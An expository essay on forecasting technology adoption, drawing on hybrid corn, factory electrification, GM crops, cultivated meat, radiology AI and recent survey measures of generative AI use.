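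In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to data from 31 states and 132 smaller districts, reducing the differences among them to three numbers: a start date, a speed and a ceiling. He defined the start date as the year a state reached a tenth of its ceiling. The table shows some of his results.

| State | Start date | r | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% |
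| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 91% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% |
| South Dakota | 1940 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% |

Hybrid corn adoption began about three months apart in North Dakota and South Dakota and grew at almost the same speed, but it had a different ceiling in each state. On the fitted curves, hybrids covered 3.8 percent of North Dakota's corn acreage and 4.6 percent of South Dakota's in 1938, and 59 and 76 percent by 1950.

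Adoption of hybrid corn started at different times in different regions mainly because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to where they could sell the most seed. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s, so for years southern farmers had nothing worth adopting. How fast adoption spread depended largely on profit. A 15 percent improvement adds more corn per acre where yields are already high, and a farmer with more acres gains more from switching.

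Profit also explained much of the variation in adoption ceilings. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, yields were so low and unreliable that hybrid seed was profitable only on irrigated or better land. A forecaster could have learned this from records of yields and farm sizes before adoption had gone far, but could have learned very little from the first few points on the adoption curve.

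Griliches could look back on most of the process, so he did not have to predict the ceilings. He plotted each state's data on graph paper that turns a logistic curve into a straight line when the ceiling is right, and varied the ceiling until the plot looked straight. He regarded the resulting curves as "a summary device, perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average".

Even with so much data, some estimated ceilings on adoption did not last. In 1957, Griliches put the ceiling for hybrid corn at 53 percent in Louisiana and 60 percent in both Mississippi and South Carolina. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) expected the South to level off at about 70 to 80 percent. This is well above all three earlier estimates, though it is a rough figure for the whole region and doesn't prove each of them wrong. He also warned that a ceiling is "not unique or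 constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn can raise it.

### Adoption lags across countries

Hybrid corn spread within one country in about two decades. To compare many technologies over two centuries, Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. They covered 15 technologies and 166 countries and found an average lag of 47 years, which became 45 in the journal version of 2010. The standard deviation was 39 years, almost as large as the average itself. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variance and differences between countries 18 percent. (Another 11 percent came from the two together, and 17 percent remained unexplained.)

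Comin and Hobijn inferred these adoption dates from the shape of each country's record, since their model implies that use of a technology grows steeply at first and then flattens out. For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. But in nearly a third of the 1,278 cases, it put adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention, and they discarded those results. This happened because some records were too noisy to show the bend in the curve, and others began long after adoption, when the curve was already nearly flat. The method can also fit a country badly because of events the model doesn't account for, such as Japan's loss of almost all its merchant fleet in the Second World War.

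In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. They too could use only 57 percent of their estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Countries with usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 25 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 24 |
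| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Liver transplants | 1963 | 19 | 19 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

Adoption lags have shortened a great deal. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag shrinks by about 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, with nearly the same trend before and after 1950. But data on the newest technologies exaggerate the change. The 4G data end in 2023, so they cannot yet show a lag of more than 14 years. They also measure availability, counting the people who live within reach of a 4G network, whereas the figures for personal computers count machines. The period in which a technology appears is by itself a weak guide to how fast it spreads. The first kidney transplant and the silicon solar cell both date from 1954, but solar power took four times as long to spread.

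A country can also adopt a technology without using it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) describes the records of 139 countries as versions of one common curve. Later arrival moves the curve sideways, and less intensive use moves it down. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. The logistic curve is much better suited to the share of hospitals that have performed a gene therapy than to the number of gene therapies hospitals perform.

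### Choosing a comparison technology

When a new product has little or no record of its own, a forecaster can borrow the adoption curve of an older one. The choice of curve then largely determines the forecast. If an AI technology invented in 2022 spreads across countries like the internet, the average country will adopt it in 2028. If it spreads like personal computers, the date is 2036, and if it spreads like electricity, 2071. There are plausible reasons for each choice. AI reaches users through the internet, it performs office work like the computer, and it has many uses across the economy like electricity.

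A technology's adoption in one place can be a poor guide to its adoption in another. According to fitted curves, hybrid corn covered about 87 percent of Iowa's corn acreage four years after reaching a tenth of its eventual maximum share there, but about 37 percent of Alabama's at the same point. Muller and Peres report in *Innovation Diffusion*, a history of diffusion research, that adoption also varies greatly between countries on the same continent. Most studies find that places where a product arrives later adopt it faster, perhaps because people have seen it succeed elsewhere. But hybrid corn reached the South later and spread more slowly there because it was less profitable.

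An earlier generation of the same product is probably the best available comparison. Muller and Peres cite several studies in which the Bass model's parameters, p and q, stayed constant from one generation to the next while the market grew, though two other studies found exceptions. The interval before rapid growth is less stable, and in a study of twelve product categories it became shorter over time. The Bass model has no separate term for this interval, so two products with very different waiting times can have similar values of p and q. A forecaster who borrows these values from an earlier generation can therefore estimate the shape of the later curve but not when it will start to rise.

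### Failures and successors

Borrowed curves are also biased because they come almost entirely from technologies that succeeded. A product that sold badly for a year and disappeared leaves too little data to fit a curve, and Lilien and colleagues note that researchers know little about how such products sell. Forecasts based on past curves therefore look favourable for nearly any new product. Collecting more curves doesn't solve this. The 213 applications in the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues also come from published studies, some of which used the same data.

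A borrowed curve is best understood as a forecast that assumes the product succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the curve shows 60 percent adoption by 2040 and the product has a 30 percent chance of success. Multiplying them gives an average of 18 percent, but actual adoption would almost never be near that figure. It would be close to zero in 70 percent of cases and near 60 percent in the rest. The correction is very large for medicines, because only about one in 15 drugs that enter Phase I is ever approved.

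Adoption of a successful technology can also stop early when a better one arrives. The logistic and Bass curves level off and stay there, but use of real technologies often declines. Comin and Hobijn's model fitted telegraphs and passenger railways worst because some of its parameters came from the United States, where both had declined while other countries were still expanding them. If a successor appears in the tenth year of the 80 percent curve above, when adoption is 33 percent, the original may never spread much further. Whether the forecast then fails depends on its wording. "Most eligible patients receive this CRISPR treatment" could be false in a year when "most eligible patients receive some form of gene editing" is true.

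Related technologies can also raise a ceiling. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) start from a logistic equation and let each technology's ceiling rise as its neighbours in a network develop. Growth can then stall at a plateau and resume years later, a pattern they compare with the history of computer chips. When they add investment to the model, high investment or strong links between technologies can produce chaotic booms and busts. The model is theoretical, and its main variable can stand for performance, production or demand, so it does not forecast how many people will adopt AI. But it shows that a plateau in the data need not be the final ceiling, even when every technology follows a simple rule.

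### When fitting works

Curve fitting works well over short periods. In the two-ceiling example, someone who chose the wrong ceiling at the start would miss the third-year figure by only a quarter of a percentage point. Curve fitting also works for processes that are mostly complete, because once new adoption has passed its peak, forecasters can use the slowdown to estimate the ceiling. But as Lilien and colleagues point out, a company has usually made its main investment decisions by then.

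Early forecasts are more reliable if the ceiling is estimated from something other than the adoption data. Lilien and colleagues recommend, for example, surveying people about whether they eventually intend to buy, and using the sales record only to estimate p and q. For a gene therapy, the number of eligible patients sets an upper limit, and the number whose insurers would pay sets a lower and often more realistic one. For hybrid corn, the ceiling could have been estimated from the profitability of the land.

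If the ceiling remains uncertain, the forecast should include several curves. The next table gives an example for a technology that has grown from 1 to 3 percent in three years. Each row has a different ceiling, with r adjusted so that the curve matches the data.

| Ceiling | r | Share in year 8 | Share in year 15 | Reaches 15% | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 11% | 19% | Year 10 | Never |
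| 40% | 0.38 | 14% | 35% | Year 8 | Never |
| 80% | 0.37 | 16% | 62% | Year 8 | Year 13 |

The date for 15 percent adoption varies by only about two years across the three ceilings, but the date for 50 percent depends almost entirely on which ceiling is right. If the forecaster gives the ceilings probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, there is a 30 percent chance that half of possible users will have adopted by year 14 and a 70 percent chance that they never will, so that milestone has no median date. Averaging the ceilings would hide the 30 percent chance of reaching 50 percent, because the averaged curve levels off at 46 percent, which is not one of the three ceilings.

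Software can calculate a margin of error for a single fitted curve. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* shows how to calculate approximate standard errors for the Bass parameters. But such margins are calculated as if the model were right and no successor or price change would alter the ceiling, so they are usually too narrow for a long-range timeline. A forecaster can report them for each curve and give the chance of outright failure separately. It also helps to name the year in which the curves should become distinguishable. In this example, a good survey in year 8 could distinguish a ceiling of 20 percent from one of 80 percent, but distinguishing 40 from 80 would still be difficult.

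## What speeds or slows adoption

Fitting a curve to adoption data gives a growth rate and a ceiling but doesn't explain either. Griliches could explain much of the spread of hybrid corn by its profitability because it faced few other obstacles. Farmers could plant the new seed with the machines they already had, no government banned it, and they got a larger harvest within a year. Most technologies face more obstacles. Some become useful only after their owners have rebuilt the workplace. Others are banned, cost too much to make, or raise the question of who pays when they go wrong.

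### Electric motors in factories

In 1900, about two decades after Edison's light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). The economist Paul David made this delay famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), where he tried to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. He noted that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from the first power stations as his readers were from the first microprocessors (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

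*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what had to change inside factories as they electrified. Previously, a steam engine turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to machines in rows parallel to it. The shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole plant. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, a single large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally each machine its own. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and shut one department without stopping the others.

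A factory owner with a working steam plant had little reason to replace it with an electric one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing steam factory costs 100 a year to run. A new electric factory costs 80 a year to run plus 30 a year to pay for the building, or 110 in total. A new steam factory costs 130. Anyone who needs a new factory will choose electricity, but the owner of the old one will keep it until it wears out. If cheaper power then cuts the electric factory's running cost to 65, its total falls to 95, and even the owner of a sound steam plant should switch. In the United States, the real price of electricity fell substantially after 1914–1917, as large central power stations replaced generators in individual factories.

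The gains from electrification were large when they came. American manufacturing output rose 64 percent between 1919 and 1929 while hours worked fell 5 percent, according to Devine's article. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a new reason to save labour just as electricity gave them new ways to do it. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth.

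Later research has challenged the idea that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in urban counties near early hydroelectric plants and farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries also used more capital and employed a different mix of workers. Gains came quickly to places with cheap power, even though they came slowly to the country as a whole. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long lags as earlier researchers.

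Damron's factory records from North Carolina support both accounts. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to switch, which fits the argument about cheap power. But factories that ran on water power switched less readily than those that ran on steam, which Damron attributes to their sunk investment. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. A map of planned power stations would have been at least as useful to a forecaster in 1905 as a survey of factory owners' opinions of electric motors.

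### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization also distorts the statistics that economists use to look for its benefits, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains. Productivity is output divided by inputs such as labour and capital. When a company retrains its staff or redesigns its procedures, it is making an investment that should raise output later, but national statistics mostly leave such investments out of output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, while people spend time on this unmeasured work, and rises later, when the investment helps to produce goods that the statistics include.

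The table follows an invented factory with 100 workers.

| Period | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning production | Goods made per year | Measured goods per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Two years of redesign | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

If statisticians valued the redesign at what those ten workers would otherwise have produced, productivity would stay at 1.00 during the two years. The later figures overstate the gain. Output per worker grows by 28 percent from the bottom of the dip, but the factory makes only 15 percent more than it did at the start. Part of that 15 percent is also a return on the redesign, which never appeared in the accounts as capital.

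The best direct evidence comes from American factories that adopted AI before chatbots arrived. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with each plant's performance records. At first, plants were 1.33 percent less productive for each additional standard deviation of AI use. Measurement alone doesn't explain the drop, because these plants also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff.

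A different method, which isolates plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, gave a loss of about 44 percent. McElheran and colleagues warn that this figure does not apply to companies that were well prepared for AI. A loss that large is also better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well.

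Plants that adopted AI early and survived grew faster later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Because these results leave out plants that closed, they somewhat overstate the growth a new adopter should expect. The data also don't show how long the dip lasted, because the surveys did not record when each plant began using AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, and that the main barriers included cost and the lack of a suitable use.

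Brynjolfsson now thinks the United States has passed the bottom of the productivity J-curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he sees the country moving into a "harvest phase". According to The Decoder, he cites productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. The Decoder also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

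One year of strong productivity growth could have other causes. The theory is also hard to refute with productivity figures alone, because slow growth can be read as the investment phase and fast growth as the gains that follow. A fair test would need separate records of the investment, such as the hours companies spent on training and redesign, to check whether the companies that invested most gained most.

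### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) seed required almost no reorganization, because farmers planted it much as they had planted ordinary seed. The crops saved them work or losses by tolerating a weedkiller or producing their own insecticide. American farmers began using GM seed in major crops in 1996, and it now covers more than 90 percent of the country's corn, cotton and soybean land, according to the US Department of Agriculture's data series *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*.

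Herbicide-tolerant soybeans rose from 17 percent of US soybean acreage in 1997 to 68 percent in 2001, 94 percent in 2014 and 96 percent in 2025, according to UkrAgroConsult's trade report *GE seed use in US sees uptick*. Assuming a ceiling of 96 percent, the 1997 and 2001 figures imply a logistic growth rate of about 0.6 a year, between the rates for hybrid corn in Texas and Wisconsin. GM corn spread more slowly. USDA's *Adoption of genetically engineered corn in the United States, by trait, 2000–24* puts its share at 25 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2003.

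Farmers in the European Union may grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810. Spanish farmers have grown it since 1998, and Spain has about 95 percent of the EU's GM crop area, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025). In 2016, four countries grew a total of 136,338 hectares, around 1 percent of the EU's maize land, according to *Europe* (Noisette, 2022). By 2022, only Spain and Portugal still grew it, on less than 100,000 hectares.

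Timing explains part of the difference. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. The first shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, by which time many Europeans no longer trusted official statements about food. Supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and in 1999 a group of governments blocked new approvals, which did not resume until 2004. In 2015 the EU let each country ban the cultivation of GM crops. Greece and Latvia were among the first to do so (Protothema, *Greece and Latvia refuse GMO maize approved by the EU*, 2015), and most other members followed for all or part of their land.

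Even without these laws, Europe would probably not have matched the American figures. MON810 protects against the corn borer, an insect that does serious damage in parts of Spain but much less in northern Europe. Even in Spain, only about a third of the maize has been GM. European farmers also grow few soybeans.

Romania is a better test of the law's effect because its farmers had already chosen the technology, planting GM soybeans on more than 100,000 hectares in 2006. The next year Romania joined the EU, which does not permit farmers to grow those soybeans, and the area fell to zero. Forecasters knew the date of accession, but they could not have predicted the drop from earlier adoption data alone.

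The EU grows few GM crops but imports large amounts for animal feed, and Guerrero describes Spain as a major consumer. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) again allowed several GM crops into the EU as food and feed but not for cultivation. It had to decide alone because the member states did not reach a sufficient majority for or against. The same thing happened with another GM maize in 2026, when votes in April and June both ended without an opinion (European Parliament, 2026).

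Golden Rice shows how long a dispute can last even when the aim is to help poor children. Researchers announced the rice in 2000, having engineered it to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills many children. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in April 2024 after farmers' and environmental groups sued. Supporters blame activists and regulators for most of the delay, but the rice would have been late anyway because the early plants contained too little beta-carotene and some later lines yielded poorly in the field.

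### Cultivated meat

Cost has been the main obstacle so far for cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks. The Dutch scientist Mark Post presented the first cultivated hamburger in London in August 2013. It cost about €250,000 to make. In 2017 the Californian firm Hampton Creek, later called Eat Just, promised to have a product on sale by the end of 2018, and its competitor Memphis Meats, now Upside Foods, was aiming for 2021.

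Eat Just made its first sale in Singapore in December 2020, and both companies won approval in the United States in June 2023. Measured by first sale, they were about two years late. But the public had understood the predicted dates to mean cultured meat in ordinary shops, and in 2023 American customers could buy it at only two restaurants. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021), written for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected 273 predictions about the industry. Of the 84 whose date had passed, 9 had come true.

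Many of those forecasters had expected costs to keep falling as they did after the first hamburger. Humbird (2021), in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, instead calculated the costs of a very large factory. Animal cells divide about once a day, while some bacteria divide every half hour, so a single bacterium in a tank can ruin the batch. The tanks must therefore be as clean as those used for medicines, and the cells need expensive nutrients. Humbird estimated that the meat would cost at least $37 a kilogram to produce, many times the wholesale price of chicken.

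The consultancy CE Delft, working for supporters of the industry, estimated in the same year that costs could reach about $6 a kilogram by 2030. It assumed far cheaper nutrients and investors willing to wait a long time for returns. The two estimates differ mainly over whether suppliers will ever sell those nutrients at food prices, which can't be settled by extrapolating from the early fall in costs.

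Forecasters became much more cautious about cultured meat. In 2022, a Rethink Priorities panel gave roughly even odds that companies would sell 100,000 tonnes of it in a single year by mid-century, or about 0.03 percent of the world's present meat production.

Events since then fit the cautious view better than the companies' dates. In 2024, Upside Foods paused its plan for a large factory in Illinois. Believer Meats built a plant in North Carolina with a planned capacity of 12,000 tonnes a year. Eight plants of that size at full capacity would still produce less than 100,000 tonnes a year. Believer received its last US approval in 2025 and closed that December. The industry entered 2026 selling small amounts in a handful of countries.

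Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, Florida and Alabama did so in 2024, and several other American states followed in 2025. These bans can't explain the low production so far, since very little was being produced before they passed. But they would matter if the cost came down, and a forecast that considers only the cost of nutrients would miss their effect.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, according to the fuller quotation in Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology*. That was a forecast of capability, but his advice about training also depended on hospitals adopting the software and then employing fewer doctors, and he gave no separate date for either.

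He has since withdrawn the advice. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016. One rich hospital is weak evidence about a whole profession, but national figures also suggest strong demand for radiologists. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000. Hospitals would be unlikely to pay that much if they expected software to take over the work soon. Narayanan reports that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and adds that nobody seems to have found anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain the projections.

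The rest of the job and the rules around it probably explain this. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also choose scans, supervise them and talk to patients and other doctors. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue, and the doctor's insurer pays. Some American insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, so a hospital that used software without a doctor would carry the risk itself. Such rules differ between countries and can change. In 2022 a Lithuanian program called ChestLink received European certification to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

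Payment rules can also make hospitals adopt a tool too early, so wide adoption doesn't prove that a tool works. In the early 2000s Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra when a clinic used software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Most American clinics adopted it. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) found that the software led to about 20 percent more biopsies without a significant increase in the share of cancers detected.

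Newer mammography software is much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

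The improvement came mostly from radiologists with AI finding more cancers at screening, since the number they missed fell much less. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening caught 73.8 and missed 26.2. With 12 percent fewer misses, a group of the same size with AI would have missed about 23. Those 23 make up 19.5 percent of its cancers, so it would have had about 118 in all, and screening would have caught about 95 of them, or about 29 percent more than without AI. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly ever to cause illness, and only longer follow-up can show how many lives the earlier diagnoses save.

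The trial supports Hinton's optimism about the technology more than his advice about jobs, since radiologists took part in both groups. But interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in the work of reading mammograms, as ecancer reported in January 2026. If this work takes up 10 percent of a department's time, the cut saves 4.4 percent of the total. If demand for scans of all kinds then grows by 4 percent a year, the department will be as busy as before in a little over a year.

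### Which causes a forecaster can see in advance

The table separates what a well-informed forecaster could have known early from what depended on decisions that people had not yet made.

| Technology | Knowable early | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | Age of existing plants, distance from cheap power | Limits on immigration, regulation of power companies |
| GM crops in Europe | Where the corn borer does damage, distrust of food regulators | The halt in approvals, the national bans of 2015 |
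| Cultivated meat | Cost of sterile tanks, slow growth of animal cells | State bans, whether investors go on paying for losses |
| AI in radiology | How much of the job is reading images, who is liable for errors | Whether insurers and courts accept a diagnosis without a doctor |

Someone usually has to look for the causes in the middle column. Humbird's calculation used mostly ordinary engineering data, and if someone had done a similar one in 2016, it could have cast doubt on the companies' dates before they missed them. Costs and old equipment also change gradually, so a forecaster can estimate a range for them.

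A single legislative vote can cut a technology's maximum adoption from 90 percent to nearly zero, so the best forecasts for such cases are conditional on whether the law passes. Forecasters can sometimes estimate the probability of a ban from existing evidence. European supermarkets were already removing GM ingredients by 1998, and Florida's early ban on cultivated meat was not very surprising given the state's large cattle industry. Someone studying electric motors in 1900 would have found it much harder to foresee the closing of American immigration, because it had nothing to do with electricity.

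Permission to use a technology can be withdrawn. A Philippine court revoked the permit for Golden Rice less than three years after the government granted it, so anyone forecasting its use in 2040 has to allow for the chance that a later court or government will change the rules again.

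## How fast AI is spreading, and what that shows

AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology by some measures, but by others most of the economy has hardly begun to use it. These can both be true because "adoption" can mean that people have tried a product, use it for much of their work, or let it finish tasks without them.

### What the measures count

| Measure | Recent figure | Place and date |
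|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion people a week use OpenAI's products | World, September 2026 |
| Workers | 39.2% used generative AI for work in the past week | US, second quarter of 2026 |
| Firms | About 17% use AI in some business function | US, late 2025 |
| Hours | AI assists 6.3% of work hours | US, second quarter of 2026 |
| Delegation | Users hand over the task in 45% of conversations with Claude | World, November 2025 |
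| Output | Coding activity is up by as much as 180%, software releases by 30% | Study reported in September 2026 |

The user total OpenAI gave in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) equals about one person in seven worldwide, but it counts someone who asked a single question the same as someone who worked with AI all week.

The figures for workers and hours come from a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Their 2025 paper, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, describes it as the first nationally representative survey of its kind in the United States. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1 to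 6.3 percent, and the share of hours workers said they saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

Dividing assisted hours by users gives about 16 percent, or between six and seven hours of a user's 40-hour week. The same calculation for late 2024 gives 14.5 percent, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from additional users rather than more assisted hours per user.

The figure for hours is a rough estimate. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* explains that the survey asks on how many days people used AI and for roughly how long. A full-time worker who answers "15 to 59 minutes" for all five days could have used it for 3 to 12 percent of the work week. The 4.1 percent for late 2024 is the midpoint of a range from 1.6 to 6.6 percent. The measure also suits chatbots better than agents, because work an agent does while its user sleeps doesn't add to the user's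 assisted hours.

The measured share of firms using AI depends on what the survey asks. In August 2025, 9.7 percent of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Later that year the Bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function, and the share was about 17 percent. A bakery that uses AI only to write its advertisements would probably answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The share of firms using AI is also lower than the share of workers using it, because most firms are small and employees can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer to adopt one.

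Anthropic measures delegation by classifying conversations with its Claude models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) found that the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task with little further discussion, rose from 27 percent in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025. Automation, which also includes conversations in which users only give feedback on Claude's attempts, reached 49 percent. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, it was 77 percent. By November 2025, according to the January 2026 edition, automation had fallen to 45 percent, and people worked together with Claude in 52 percent of conversations. These are shares of one company's traffic, so the total amount of delegated work may have grown even as its share fell.

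Delegating work to AI does not always lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The gap between 180 and 30 percent need not mean that the extra code is useless. Suppose that coding is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast but leaves design, testing and approval as they were. The work per release then falls from 100 to

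64 + 36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 77,

so the same people can produce 30 percent more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56 percent more. Other explanations are possible too. Developers may write more code per release, or start more projects that they never finish. Downloads depend on how much new software people want, which faster programming doesn't change.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues compared American occupations with different exposure to generative AI and found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs as the technology spread. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Both results can be true if the losses fall on a group too small to show in an occupation's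 totals.

### The case for slow diffusion

In April 2025 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They start by distinguishing invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use the methods) and adoption, each of which has its own speed limit.

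*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) further divides adoption into two processes. Individuals learn to use a product, slowly but fairly predictably. Organisations and laws also have to change, which is much less predictable because many people must agree. The paper's example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

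They also argue that "deployment is not diffusion", since a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability without many of them using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. But the obstacle was that users had to pick these models from a menu, and one software update removed most of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the thinking mode automatically, and its use rose dramatically, which partly undercuts the example.

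A third premise is that consequential uses spread more slowly than trivial ones. Surveys by the American Medical Association show that most doctors use AI, but this includes software that types up their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technology has already sped up much of what AI is good at, so the remaining delays are often ones AI can't easily reduce. Competition may also cancel out the gains in law and science. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can file twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and the court has more work.

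Narayanan and Kapoor's comparisons with earlier technologies are less convincing. A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They object that it took another year to reach 200 million, so growth had slowed once curious people had tried it. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to Tech.eu, so the slowdown, like the early growth, was a poor guide to how many people would eventually use it.

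The original essay also questions the finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of its release, while only 20 percent used personal computers within three. Computers were expensive, whereas a chatbot can be free, and early computer owners may have used their machines for many more hours than people use chatbots. Appel and colleagues, using similar data, call the speed of adoption "unprecedented". The disagreement is about whether to measure adoption by the number of users or by hours of use, and more surveys of either kind won't settle it.

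Other writers still found AI's spread unremarkable in late 2026. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were adopting AI "in the most normal way imaginable". In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the change could take a century. Lambert thinks this is partly because AI has given most people no tangible new goods, and because society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions.

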